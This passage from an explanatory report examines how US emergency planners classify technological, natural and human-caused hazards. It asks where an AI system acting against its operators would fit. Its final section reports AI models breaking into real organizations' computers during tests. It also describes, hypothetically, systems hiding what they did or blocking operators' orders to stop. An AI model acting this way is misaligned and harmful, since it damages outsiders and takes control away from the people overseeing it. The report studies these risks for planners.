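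FEMA discusses AI among the main findings of the 2024 report as something that adversaries use. The examples include larger cyber attacks, more convincing foreign propaganda, false data fed to the sensors of critical infrastructure, and help for amateurs who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In each example, a person or government intends harm and AI makes it easier, so they all fit the human-caused category. FEMA does not discuss in these findings the different problem of an AI system that pursues its own goal against the people running it.

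### RAND's evaluation

The RAND evaluation is the most thorough outside review of THIRA. FEMA requested it in 2022, and it also covers the hazard identification and risk assessment (HIRA) that communities carry out when they write a hazard mitigation plan. Barnosky and colleagues examined completed assessments from a sample of states, urban areas, local governments, tribes and territories, and heard from 259 people in 78 interviews and listening sessions.

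The category matters in mitigation plans because a HIRA must cover natural hazards but need not cover technological or human-caused ones, though some do. A county can meet the requirement without mentioning an upstream dam, except perhaps as part of its flood risk. Covering an AI system acting against its operators would be optional whether it was classed as a technological or a human-caused hazard.

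The THIRA and the HIRA overlap a good deal. In ten of the 15 states that the researchers compared, the two shared at least half of their hazards. States in the sample spent an average of more than 2,000 hours a year on both processes combined. By FEMA's estimates, a tribe that completed both and applied for a tribal homeland security grant would spend more than 900 hours, and five tribal officials told the researchers that they were solely responsible for this work.

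Communities may not get much in return. In a survey after the assessments, respondents generally said they used their THIRAs widely for planning and exercises, but in interviews, state and local officials frequently said they used them only to secure grants. The interviews seem more believable, because people who depend on a grant have little reason to call its paperwork useless in a survey. FEMA staff told the researchers that many communities submit solid data but that a significant proportion "merely guess at or even manipulate their data". This weakens the case for standard wording, because a national total that includes these guesses looks more precise than it is.

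Barnosky and colleagues also found that FEMA had designed neither process to anticipate events that differ from historical conditions. They were thinking mainly of climate change, but the finding applies even more to a technology with a short record. Fewer than half of the HIRAs they reviewed addressed future or emerging hazards. More than half of the states and urban areas in the sample did their THIRAs without anyone from a private company or a critical utility. These organizations are the most likely to be running a powerful AI system and would be the first to know if it stopped obeying them.

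The researchers suggested that FEMA give communities a set of risk assessment methods, including some suited to "novel and unpredictable events", and train officials to choose among them. They also recommended risk matrices, grids that rank hazards by likelihood and severity. A matrix would require communities to estimate likelihood, which THIRA mostly sets aside. For a hazard with no history, a community would have to justify a numerical estimate or at least a likelihood category.

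### The process in 2026

The president set up a council in January 2025 to recommend changes to FEMA, two months before ordering the review of Presidential Policy Directive 8. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has since reported that broader reform might address long-standing problems with disaster assistance. A single state-level figure can hide gaps within a state. Officials at every level told GAO that capabilities vary widely within states, and that a rural county can struggle even in a state with plenty of resources.

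None of this has visibly changed how FEMA teaches the process. Its training page still has the three steps, and officials still begin with a list of hazards.

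## What counts as a technological hazard

FEMA gives officials listing hazards for a THIRA only a short definition of "technological": accidents, or the failures of systems and structures. Under this definition, the harm must come from something people built, that thing must fail or have an accident, and the harm must be unintended. A neglected dam that collapses meets all three conditions, but many other events that planners call technological meet only some of them.

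### The conditions taken separately

A natural formation can pose almost the same danger as a human-made structure. FEMA's 1997 hazard survey gives an example in its chapter on dams. After Mount St. Helens, a volcano in Washington State, erupted in May 1980, a natural barrier was holding back Spirit Lake. It might have given way above nearby communities, so crews pumped out water to prevent a flood. A failed concrete dam would have caused a similar flood, but this danger was natural by FEMA's definition because nobody had built the barrier.

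A system can also do harm without breaking. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 SNRA Working Papers* (FEMA, 2015) explains that the electric grid's controls deliberately shut down undamaged equipment when a sudden change in supply or demand makes the grid unstable. Customers then lose power because the controls worked as designed. Of the 612 outages it counts between 2005 and 2014, 74 came from load shedding or voltage reduction, in which operators cut or lower some customers' supply to protect the rest of the grid.

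Whether such a blackout is a "failure" depends on how broadly the word is defined. A system fails in the narrow sense when a part breaks, and in the broad sense when it doesn't do what people need it to do, even if every part works. FEMA seems to have meant the broad sense in 1997, because its survey listed failures of software performance separately from the physical destruction of computers. Code doesn't physically break, so a performance failure has to mean that a program did the wrong thing, or did the right thing too slowly or not at all.

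A disaster can meet the condition about intent even when it results from deliberate choices. In 1972 a privately owned dam made of mining waste failed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 125 people and leaving more than 3,000 homeless. According to FEMA, its owners had neither designed nor built it to acceptable engineering standards. FEMA also lists negligent operation, such as leaving the gates shut when the water is high, among the causes of dam failure. People sometimes make these choices knowing the danger, but the resulting floods still count as technological because nobody intended to cause them.

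Illegal dumping is harder to classify. A company that tips chemical waste into a river to save money acts deliberately, but it may not want to poison anyone, even if it is willing to take that risk. *Alternative Classification Schemes for Man-Made Hazards* (2016), a paper by UN agencies in the Inter-Agency Coordination Group on Industrial and Chemical Accidents, points out that words like "accident", "spill" and "leak" exclude deliberate acts, including dumping and sabotage. It asks governments to decide whether to count events that result from crime or negligence. FEMA's categories don't settle the matter either, because the dumping was no accident and the company is not much like a terrorist.

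### Two tests at once

The three categories classify events by whether the harm came from nature or from people, and by whether someone intended it. Those two questions have four possible combinations of answers, but there are only three categories.

| Source of the harm | Nobody intends the harm | Someone intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Natural hazard: an earthquake | Human-caused incident: the deliberate release of a natural germ |
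| People and what they build | Technological hazard: a chlorine leak | Human-caused incident: a bombing |

To classify a hazard, officials first have to ask whether someone meant to do harm. If no one did, they then ask whether the source was natural. Anthrax bacteria occur in soil, for example, but the SNRA counts any terrorist release of a biological agent as adversarial. "Human-caused" is a poor name for the deliberate category because people also cause accidental chlorine leaks.

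Other classifications use only origin or only intent. *Exploring the Space of Possibilities in Cascading Disasters with Catastrophe Dynamics*, a study of how one disaster sets off another, sorts events by origin and doesn't separate accidental from malicious ones, so a chlorine leak and a chlorine attack fall in the same category. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, a study of European health security, has a scale for intent that gives natural and accidental events the same code, so the leak is grouped with a hurricane. DHS made the same division in its 2011 risk assessment, which set out to compare adversarial threats with "non-adversarial (natural and accidental) hazards" (*Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011 Unclassified Documentation of Findings*, 2015).

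Using both tests separates the leak from the attack and the hurricane. This is useful because a leak calls for better valves, an attack calls for police work, and a hurricane calls for neither. But the technological category then has two boundaries, one with natural hazards and one with deliberate harm, and officials disagree about both.

### The term in research

The researchers who developed the idea of technological hazard in the 1980s did not exclude intentional harm. In *The nature of technological hazard*, Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) scored 93 hazards on physical, biological and social scales, including one for intentionality. They called each hazard's profile of scores its "hazardousness". In pilot experiments, the profile seemed to capture much of what worries ordinary people about hazards, and they suggested using it to decide which hazards to manage first.

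Robert Kates, one of the three, later summarized the work in *Managing Technological Hazards*. The group had found five features that distinguish extremely hazardous technologies. The first was "intentional design as biocides", meaning they were made to kill living organisms (pesticides). The others were long-delayed harm (asbestos), the potential for catastrophe (jumbo jets), constant and widespread harm (motor vehicles) and possible damage to the whole planet (acid rain).

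A pesticide is dangerous because it does what it was designed to do, so under this scheme it can be a technological hazard even when nothing fails. Intent in this scheme is a matter of degree and depends on what a product is for, whereas FEMA considers what someone was trying to do on a particular occasion. A farmer who accidentally spills a pesticide didn't mean to hurt anyone, even though the product is designed to kill.

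The research group also defined technological hazard much more broadly than the SNRA did. *Methods for Analyzing and Comparing Technological Hazards* (Hohenemser, Goble and colleagues, 1986) cites an estimate that the "undesired side effects of technology" are associated with 17 to 31 percent of US mortality. That would be several hundred thousand deaths a year, compared with about 26 a year for the SNRA's four technological events. The two figures are compatible because the SNRA left out most everyday harm.

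The sociologist Charles Perrow changed the idea of failure in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which, in Kates's summary, located high hazard in systems that are complex, tightly coupled and capable of catastrophe. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. Tight coupling means there is little slack between parts, so the failure of one starts a process people can't stop.

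In a hypothetical chemical plant, a minor leak from a seal drips onto a pressure sensor, which gives a false reading. The control system closes a valve, as it should for that reading, and pressure builds in a pipe that no operator is watching. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because a system built this way will have them sooner or later, however rare they are. Replacing the seal fixes this fault, but some other combination of events could still cause an accident.

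Kates mentions another source of surprise, the interaction between biological and technological systems, which the ecologist C. S. Holling studied. When farmers spray a field, the resistant insects survive, and the spray gradually stops working. This conflicts with DHS's view that only risks from people are adaptive, because the insect population changes in response to the countermeasure without any insect planning it. Adaptation alone therefore does not show that there is an adversary.

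### Germs, migrants and the border with nature

Foot-and-mouth disease shows that the line between natural and technological hazards is uncertain. The virus infects cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals but does not significantly harm people. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Findings* (2015) classify the "unintentional introduction" of the virus into livestock as a natural hazard. But "introduction" suggests that somebody brought the virus in, and it can travel on objects as well as in animals.

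The SNRA based its estimates on a simulation in which an infected feral pig passes the virus to a herd of 2,000 dairy cows in California. According to the assessment's data sheet, *Animal Disease Outbreak*, any infected animal that joined the herd would lead to similar results. Direct losses range from $2.3 billion if the disease is detected after 7 days to $69 billion if it is detected after 22. They come from lost exports and the cost of controlling the disease, which includes killing infected and exposed animals. The outbreak counts as a natural hazard whether a wild pig starts it or a farmer unintentionally starts it by buying a sick cow.

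Like the foot-and-mouth virus, *Salmonella* is a natural germ that can spread from farms without anyone intending it, yet the SNRA classifies accidental food contamination as technological. Failed safety checks in a human-made system don't explain the different treatment, because dairy farms and the food supply are both human-made systems where such checks can fail. The reason may be that people who study animal diseases work more closely with those who study human ones. In 2011 the analysts discussed foot-and-mouth disease and pandemic influenza together under a separate heading.

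The SNRA lists food contamination a second time, as a terrorist attack. Bacteria in a salad would be a technological hazard if a worker had failed to wash his hands, but an adversarial one if he had added them on purpose. Doctors would treat the patients the same way in either case, and would probably have to start before anyone knew whether the contamination was deliberate. The category here depends on the result of an investigation, so it is of little use on the first day.

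Antibiotic resistance, also added in 2015, was classified as a natural hazard. Bacteria evolve naturally, but doctors and farmers unintentionally speed up the process by using antibiotics. If unintended human causes were enough to make a hazard technological, antibiotic resistance would count as a technological hazard.

They were enough for FEMA to class migrant surges as technological/accidental the same year, although a surge involves no machine or equipment failure and the migrants cross the border deliberately. According to a footnote in the findings, the event belongs to a class of "human-caused unintentional events", which FEMA labeled technological/accidental "for consistency with the 2011 SNRA". FEMA had kept the old label even though the category had come to include events that the label didn't describe.

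Migration would have fit better in a separate category for social events. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* (Mignan, 2022) has a socio-economic category, and the UN agencies considered a group of social hazards that included riots, stampedes and currency devaluation. FEMA had only three categories. Migration wasn't an act of nature and the migrants weren't adversaries, so FEMA classified it as a technological hazard.

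### When one hazard sets off another

FEMA's training course teaches that no hazard exists in isolation, and that a hurricane can lead to flooding, dam failures and hazardous material spills. Specialists use the term "natech" for a technological accident set off by a natural event. In 1994 Tropical Storm Alberto damaged about 230 dams in Georgia, which FEMA's 1997 survey describes as probably the largest number ever damaged in one event. An official could count this as one natural disaster or as about 230 technological ones.

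The UN disaster office's definition, which Fraunhofer's *Technological Hazard* reproduces, allows technological hazards to arise directly from the effects of a natural one. Classification therefore depends on the immediate source, so a dam failure is technological even when a storm caused it. The rule is clear, but the category alone doesn't show that a storm was involved.

The UN agencies suggested recording both the hazard and its trigger in a grid, with hazards such as fires, explosions and chemical contamination in the rows and triggers in the columns. The triggers include natural hazards, design errors, human error, poor maintenance and "unknown". An official could report a chemical leak under "unknown" on the first day and later move it to "human error" without changing the kind of hazard. The agencies acknowledged that countries might fill in such a grid inconsistently, especially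 for events with several causes.

Overlapping causes are also why the SNRA requires the events in its main comparison to be mutually exclusive. Suppose hurricanes kill ten people a year, four of them by breaking dams, and dam failures in good weather kill another two. A table that listed ten deaths for hurricanes and six for dam failures would add up to 16, although only 12 people died.

Under the rule, grid failures and urban fires went on the "cross-cutting" list in 2015. FEMA could not easily have split grid failures between the natural and technological categories. In the working papers' figures, weather, wildfires and earthquakes caused 325 of the 612 outages, and equipment, fuel and load problems caused the other 287. The natural causes account for 72 percent of the customers affected but only 48 percent of the electricity demand lost, so which category is larger depends on the measure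 used.

FEMA avoided the choice by defining grid failure as having any "natural or accidental (non-adversarial)" cause. This definition excludes deliberate attacks but does not separate natural causes from accidental ones. FEMA kept physical attacks on the grid in the main comparison, along with severe space weather, which does much of its damage through the grid.

But the rule against overlap wasn't applied evenly. Dam failures, the standard example of a technological hazard, stayed in the main comparison with floods and hurricanes, even though FEMA had found years earlier that prolonged rain causes most dam failures. Under a strict application of the rule, they would have moved to the cross-cutting list too.

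### How official lists differ

US government bodies do not agree on what counts as a technological hazard. In one course glossary, FEMA defines "adversarial/human-caused hazards" as including both technological hazards and intentional acts. The examples include the failure of a 911 computer system, terrorist attacks and riots. The glossary has only two main categories, natural and adversarial/human-caused, so a corroded chlorine tank falls under the second.

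*Identifying Technological Hazards*, from another FEMA course, treats technological hazards as a separate category and attributes them to accidents, infrastructure failures "or certain human activities". Its examples include computer database failures and urban fires, the latter of which the SNRA had set apart.

State lists differ as well. Maryland's public preparedness site, MDReady, lists cybersecurity beside dam failures and power outages in *Technological Disasters*. *Hazard Identification and Grouping*, from the Georgia Emergency Management and Homeland Security Agency (GEMA), puts cyber incidents under human-caused hazards, but it also puts hazardous material releases there, including leaks from storage. The table compares these state lists with the SNRA and a guide for state transportation agencies from the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering.

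| Event | SNRA (2015) | Georgia | Maryland | Transportation guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | Technological | Technological | Technological | Technological |
| Chemical leak | Technological | Human-caused | Technological | Technological |
| Accidental radiation release | Technological | Human-caused | Technological | Technological |
| Cyber attack | Human-caused | Human-caused | Technological | Technological |
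| Power failure without an attack | Cross-cutting | Technological | Technological | Technological |
| Food-borne illness | Technological | Natural | Not listed | Not listed |

Only dam failures are in the same category across the sources. Some of the other differences are probably accidents of drafting, since preparedness web pages aren't written to develop a theory of hazards, but most follow from the two tests. Maryland and the transportation guide seem to classify a cyber attack by the equipment involved, while FEMA's planning guide classifies it by the attacker. Georgia lists both "technical" and "hostile" radiation releases as human-caused, so it doesn't separate them by intent. It appears to reserve "technological" for structures and networks that stop working.

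The transportation guide makes yet another distinction, describing collisions between vehicles or vessels as human-caused but listing train derailments in its table as technological hazards. Perhaps collisions are classed as human-caused because a person is operating the vehicle, but that is usually true of trains as well.

PreventionWeb, the United Nations' disaster-reduction site, uses the term "technological hazard" more broadly than any of these. Its page *Technological hazard* includes weapons systems, computer viruses and identity theft among its examples, which suggests that such a hazard can be entirely deliberate if it works through technology.

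### A category for what is left over

In practice, planners call a hazard technological when people helped cause it, nobody meant to do harm, and planners don't customarily treat it as natural. The category is largely what remains after they take out acts of nature and deliberate attacks. Its most familiar members are dams and chemical plants, but migration could also qualify, even though it is nothing like them.

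International record-keeping shows the same tendency. The GLIDE system, which gives each disaster a number so that databases can match their records, has separate codes for tornadoes, flash floods, tsunamis and many other natural events. It has a single code for all technological disasters, so a factory explosion and a ferry sinking get the same one. The UN agencies thought this might reflect who uses GLIDE, since users can add detail in their own databases.

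A remainder category is useful because it can include new kinds of accident without anyone amending the scheme, and officials can use it for unintended hazards they don't understand. That may be enough for a checklist. But planners can infer very little from membership about what to do, because a broken dam, a contaminated salad and a crowded border crossing need different specialists and equipment. They also can't assume that a hazard in the category involves a broken part, or even a machine.

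The category also depends on whose intentions count. When a dam or a chemical tank fails, only people could have intended the harm, such as the owner, the operator or a saboteur. If none of them did, the event is technological. By the same reasoning, an AI system that acts against its operators would be a technological hazard by default, as long as no person wanted what it did. But the system might be working well and steering toward the outcome that did the damage. The default therefore holds only if a machine's pursuit of an outcome doesn't count as intent, which depends on who or what can be an adversary.

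## What counts as an adversary, and how adversaries are assessed

DHS uses the word "adversary" only for people and the groups they form. But it defines some related terms without mentioning people, so whether an event counts as deliberate can depend on which definition an official uses.

### Definitions that require a person and definitions that require an act

| Term | How DHS defines it | What the definition requires |
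|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An "individual, group, organization, or government" that does harm or intends to | A person or a body of people |
| Adaptive risk | Risk that includes threats "intentionally caused by humans" | People who act intentionally |
| Intent | "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective" | A mind or a desire, with no mention of whose |
| Intentional hazard | A source of harm created by "a deliberate action or a planned course of action" | A deliberate or planned act |
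| Accidental hazard | A source of harm created by "negligence, error, or unintended failure" | Carelessness, a mistake or a failure nobody intended |

An adversary doesn't have to be capable of doing harm. A group that wants to build a bomb but doesn't know how is already an adversary, and DHS would call it a threat once it also had the capability.

DHS's definition of an intentional hazard requires a deliberate action or a plan, but doesn't specify who has to act or plan. DHS probably saw no need to specify this in 2010, when only people planned attacks. The definition, read literally, could cover a goal-directed AI system that worked out a series of steps to disable its operators' controls. On that reading, the system would be an intentional hazard but not an adversary.

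DHS's definition of intent doesn't settle whether something without a mind can act deliberately. The phrase "state of mind" supports the objection that it can't. But the definition continues "or desire to achieve an objective", which might describe a system that keeps working toward an outcome, depending on whether a desire has to involve feelings. DHS was thinking of terrorists, and analysts consider a terrorist's intent and capability when they estimate how likely an attack is.

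The same system could also be an accidental hazard if a company had negligently deployed it without enough testing. The definitions don't rule out one event being both.

### The rule for cyber events

The *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* needed a stricter rule for cyber events, because a computer failure can result from an attack, a mistake or a broken part. It counted events that any type of human actor caused intentionally, including hackers, activists, states, terrorists, malicious insiders and criminals. It excluded accidents, unintentional breaches, and events that people had not caused, such as equipment malfunctions and natural disasters, along with espionage and direct attacks on defense systems.

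This rule covers more attackers than the descriptions of the eight terrorist attacks, which all specify a "hostile non-state actor", but it still requires a human and an intention. The 2011 assessment would have had no category for an AI system shutting down a bank's network without anyone wanting it to. The shutdown would not have counted as a cyber event, however carefully the system had planned it, or as a technological event, because all four of those involved the escape of something physical.

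It also had no place for the "flash crash" of May 2010. Complex automated trades on Wall Street made prices so unstable that about $1 trillion in value disappeared within minutes, and some stocks fell by more than 90 percent before recovering. Nobody had intended this, so it did not qualify as a cyber event. But a July 2015 working draft, *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), shows that the project team included the crash in a list of past incidents for the experts who were estimating how often cyber attacks on data would happen. The same list included a real attack from 2007, in which criminals broke into a Seattle hospital's networks and crashed the intensive care unit's network.

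The team wanted the experts to think about how much damage an attack could do, and the crash is reasonable evidence of that because the damage from a market collapse depends more on how the market works than on who or what started it. But the experts had to estimate how often people will attack, and an accident is much weaker evidence of that.

In 2013 officials renamed the event from "Cyber Attack against Data" to "Cyber Event affecting Data" because stakeholders had raised concerns. The rule still excluded accidents, although the new name sounds as if it includes them.

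Any rule about intent is hard to apply when the people responsible hide what they did. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, a religious community in Oregon, put *Salmonella* in the salad bars of eight restaurants. The contamination made 751 people ill and sent 45 to the hospital. The members were testing a plan to poison the county's water supply on Election Day, so that fewer people would vote and their candidates could win. Investigators discovered that the contamination was deliberate only a year later, after the commune had collapsed and a criminal investigation had found its secret laboratory.

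Until then the outbreak looked like an accident, and an accident of that size would have fallen below the SNRA's threshold. The threshold applied only to accidental contamination, so the outbreak would have qualified once it was known to be an attack.

### Estimating how often accidents happen

The SNRA's measure of risk, frequency times harm, required a frequency for every event. For most technological events, analysts counted past cases. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that manages dams, supplied data on US dam failures, and analysts used the failures between 1960 and 2009 that had killed at least one person. If one dam's collapse caused another to fail, they counted both as a single event. They then calculated three figures:

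- **Best estimate, 0.54 a year:** the average over the period, which corresponds to 27 failures in 50 years.
- **Low estimate, 0.17 a year:** one divided by the longest gap between failures, about six years.
- **High estimate, 3 a year:** the largest number of failures in any single year.

The low and high figures describe the quietest stretch and the worst year, not a margin of error for the average. If the failures happened independently and at a steady rate, 27 in 50 years would put the long-run average between about 0.4 and 0.8 a year, with 95 percent confidence. This narrower range applies to the future only if dams keep failing as they did in the past.

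Reactor accidents are too rare to count in this way, so the analysts relied on engineering models. An application to renew a nuclear plant's license includes an estimate of how often the reactor's core is likely to be damaged. Engineers can produce such an estimate with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They give each fault a probability, such as the chance that a pump won't start, and combine these into a probability for the accident.

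The analysts' simulation, based on the applications for a number of reactors, gave 0.0093 accidents a year for the whole country, or about one every 108 years. With roughly 100 US reactors operating at the time, that is about one chance in 10,000 per reactor each year. The owners had prepared their figures for a different purpose, to decide whether safety upgrades were worth the cost. But when the analysts repeated the simulation with data from a 1990 government study of five plants, the best estimates were within a factor of ten.

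The high reactor estimate (0.014) is about twice the low one (0.0062), while the high estimate for dam failures is about 18 times the low one. The reactor range expresses uncertainty about an average, while the dam range reflects how much the number of failures varies over time, so the narrower reactor range doesn't mean that analysts understood reactor accidents better. A model also leaves out any faults that its engineers didn't think of.

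Analysts used expert judgment for some natural hazards too. Health specialists at DHS estimated the frequency of foot-and-mouth disease, and specialists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated the frequency of flu pandemics, based partly on pandemics since 1729. But most estimates for natural and technological hazards came from records.

### Asking experts how often attacks happen

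For attacks, analysts relied mainly on experts and on terrorism models partly built on expert judgment. One DHS model supplied the frequencies of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Another supplied the frequencies of attacks using explosives or aircraft as weapons. It accounted for which kinds of attack terrorists would prefer and how likely government programs were to stop them.

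The analysts couldn't find suitable data for armed assaults or the two cyber events, so in July 2011 they turned to expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists when records are too thin. Specialists from six agencies, including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, attended a half-day session on cyber events. They discussed which events should count and began giving estimates. Four of the agencies then filled in a form, which the larger group reviewed.

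The experts gave separate frequencies for different targets. For attacks on data, the targets were financial institutions, public health and emergency systems, and the internet. For attacks with physical effects, the questions covered dam, electric grid and transportation failures, and chemical and reactor releases. The session on armed assaults was similar but smaller, and did not specify targets. The team interviewed one specialist in domestic terrorism separately.

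The experts didn't have to name an exact number. They decided whether an event would happen more or less than once a year, and then chose a range, or "bin":

- **More than once a year:** 1 to 10 events a year, 11 to 100, 101 to 400, or more than 400.
- **Less than once a year:** a 50 percent chance each year, 25 percent, 10 percent, or 1 percent or less.

Bins are sensible when nobody can justify a precise figure, but the lowest bin is very wide. An expert who expected a cyber attack to cause a reactor release once in a century would have chosen the same bin as one who expected it once in a million years. If such a release killed 230 people, the SNRA's figure for an accidental release, expected deaths per year would be 2.3 by the first estimate and about 0.0002 by the second.

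Frequency estimates for the same disaster also came from different sources depending on its cause. The estimate for an accidental dam failure came from 50 years of records, while the estimate for a hacker opening the dam's gates came from a few specialists choosing between frequency ranges. None of the agencies had formally vetted the specialists' estimates.

All the attack frequencies count only successful attacks. The experts considered what adversaries wanted and were able to do, but the analysts didn't record these judgments separately or put numbers on them. So if an adversary later gained a new capability, nobody could adjust that part of the estimate without going back to the experts.

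A National Research Council committee had warned DHS about this a year earlier. Its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that DHS often chose terrorism experts based on who was available. The committee wanted DHS to write down the experts' assumptions about intent and capability, explain any disagreements and check over time how accurate the estimates were. The SNRA's elicitation was more structured than the process the committee criticized, but it still left those assumptions implicit.

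### Why records are a poor guide to an opponent who adapts

Past failures are a good guide to future ones only if the causes keep working in the same way. Unlike a natural flood, a person who wants to cause one can look for the weakest dam and wait until the engineer is on vacation.

Suppose a chemical tank has two safeguards against overfilling, an alarm to alert staff and an automatic shutoff valve. Each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely, both fail 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or once in 10,000.

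Now suppose someone wants the tank to overflow. If they can tell when the alarm is out of order, they can start overfilling the tank then. Only the valve has to fail, so they succeed once in 100 attempts, which is 100 times as often as the original calculation suggests. If each safeguard is out of order for 1 percent of the year, independently, both are out of order at once for a total of about 53 minutes a year. Someone who can check both safeguards can wait until then and succeed on almost every attempt.

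They could also look for a weakness that the safeguards share. If the alarm and the valve run on the same computer network, one stolen password might disable both. Shared weaknesses cause accidents too, and a careful engineer would include a common power supply in the fault tree. But an opponent can find a shared weakness and exploit it deliberately, so it may matter more often than its rate of accidental failure suggests.

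DHS calculated a 0.15 percent chance of a successful attack by multiplying the 5 percent chance of an attempt by the failure rates of the guards and the security equipment. This assumed that the guards and equipment would fail independently. But if the attacker had help from an insider who could get past the guards and switch off the equipment, every attempt would succeed, and the chance of a successful attack would be 5 percent, more than 30 times higher.

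DHS recognizes the general problem, which it calls "threat shifting". Adversaries who meet an obstacle may delay an attack, put more resources into it, choose another target or change their method. The new attack can be worse than the one they planned. A record of past attacks can therefore be misleading, because it shows what attackers did against old defenses, which defenders may have changed in response to those attacks.

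Shifting can also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because a delay gives investigators more time and a more complicated plan gives them more to find. The Oregon poisoning may be an example. Federal investigators didn't realize the outbreak was deliberate, but their presence may still have deterred the group from carrying out its Election Day plan.

### The debate over threat × vulnerability × consequence

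Analysts often calculate the risk from a hazard by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a dangerous height, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee then fails, and the consequence is the damage that follows. For terrorism, the threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack, and the vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds.

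Forecasters have used the method for floods since work on the Thames in the nineteenth century. The National Research Council judged the department's models for natural hazards to be close to the state of the art, because analysts had extensive data and could compare predictions with what happened. Even good models can be off by a factor of three to ten, or more. For example, 50 to 100 years of measurements on a river aren't enough to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood reliably, although geological traces of ancient floods help.

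The committee thought that dividing terrorism risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence was reasonable, but that multiplying the three was not an adequate way to calculate it, because the factors usually depend on one another.

Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a terrorist will attack one of two places, a train station or a market. An attack on either has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. A successful attack would kill 100 people at the station or 80 at the market, so the terrorist would choose the station. The risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 deaths a year.

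The city then puts up barriers that cut the chance of success at the station to 10 percent. The estimated risk there falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 death a year, four fewer than before. But the terrorist now prefers the market, where the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 = 4 deaths a year, so the barriers save only one life a year. The estimate of four lives saved would be right only if the threat to the station stayed the same after its vulnerability changed.

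In principle, analysts can allow for this by estimating each factor given the values of the others, and then multiplying. The committee accepted this, but thought that such a calculation could not easily represent feedback, in which a decision about one factor changes the rest. It recommended that DHS look at alternatives to fixed probabilities:

- **Game theory and attacker-defender models** work out how an attacker would respond to each possible defense, so that the defender can choose the one that leaves the attacker with the worst options.
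- **Bayesian methods** start with an estimate of the threat and revise it as new evidence comes in.

These alternatives need assumptions of their own. The example above works only if the terrorist knows about the barriers, wants to kill as many people as possible and can change targets easily. Some attackers care more about a particular building than about the number of deaths, and anyone relying on a model that gets this wrong could send the guards to the wrong place.

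The contrast between natural hazards and terrorism also isn't absolute. The committee noted that better flood protection encourages people to build on the floodplain, so a stronger levee can increase the damage when it does fail. With floods, as with terrorism, a change in vulnerability affects the consequences. But the homebuilders aren't trying to cause a flood, and planners can observe new houses going up more easily than a terrorist's change of target.

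In 2008, the National Research Council advised that the model DHS used to assess biological attacks "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until the department had corrected the model's deficiencies. DHS replied that it was addressing most of the recommendations. In 2010, the Council found the changes too small and the model still too complicated, because it required far more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of biological terrorism could support. It also concluded that, apart from those for natural disasters, none of the department's risk analysis methods that it had seen were yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

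The National Research Council still recommended that DHS use the framework of threat, vulnerability and consequence, while recognizing how complex each factor becomes for terrorism. That seems right, since all three are still useful to assess for an attack, even if nobody should multiply the results.

Officials have also found ways to depend less on estimates of the threat. In some grant programs, FEMA cut the weight of threat in its formula from 0.20 to 0.10. Analysts can also use break-even analysis, which finds how likely an attack would have to be for a defense to be worth its cost. A defense that costs $2 million a year and would certainly stop an attack that does $1 billion of damage pays for itself if the chance of that attack is at least 0.2 percent a year. Officials then only have to decide whether the real chance is above or below 0.2 percent.

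The SNRA avoided part of the problem for armed assaults and cyber events by asking experts directly for the frequency of successful attacks. Its analysts therefore didn't have to multiply threat by vulnerability, though the experts had to combine the two in their heads. The analysts acknowledged that terrorists can respond to the country's defenses, and some of the models behind their figures accounted for attackers' preferences. But the assessment did not model how tactics would evolve, and a fixed annual frequency can't show what attackers would do after a new defense appeared.

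The estimates for accidents had a different weakness because they relied on past records, which DHS admitted might miss rare, severe accidents. The high estimates of deaths were often just the worst case on record, and the analysts warned that deadlier accidents were possible.

### A later approach

DHS later commissioned an assessment that used less precise measures of frequency. RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a set of slides, describes frequency on a scale from daily to once in a thousand years. It separately scores how predictable each hazard is and how precise the estimates are. This is a better way to present a guess, because officials can see that the figure for a terrorist attack is less reliable than the one for a hurricane.

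The slides also describe an earlier experiment in which members of the public ranked ten hazards by how much they worried about them. In workshops lasting five to six hours, 26 people studied and discussed the risks, while another 528 answered a survey without any discussion. The survey group ranked cyber attacks and bombings much higher than the workshop groups did, and ranked pandemics, hurricanes and earthquakes lower. The workshop groups were small and unrepresentative, but the results suggest that people give deliberate harm extra weight at first, and less after looking at the figures.

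*Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (Willis, Tighe and colleagues, 2018) separates attacks from accidents. It lists terrorist threats and cyber threats under their own headings, and has a single entry for infrastructure hazards, which covers technical failures and industrial accidents "caused by human error or age". If an AI system worked around its operators' controls, age would not be the cause, and it might be hard to identify a human error that was. The ​system would fit better under cyber threats if an attacker didn't have to be human. For estimating the risk, though, it matters more whether the system changes what it does when people try to stop it, because records of past faults would then be a poor guide to its behavior too.

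## AI systems that have acted outside their operators' wishes

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their AI models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests. These incidents and the experiments that followed give some idea of what AI systems do when obstacles or people get in their way.

These cases involve three kinds of conduct that are easily confused. Suppose a company asks an AI system to win a contract. If the system breaks into a rival's computers to read the rival's bid, it harms an outsider. If the company had told it to leave other firms' computers alone, it also disregards its operators' instructions. If it hides what it did from its operators or blocks their order to stop, it works against them. Most of the real incidents involve only harm to outsiders, and the clearest evidence of systems working against their operators comes from simulations.

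### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

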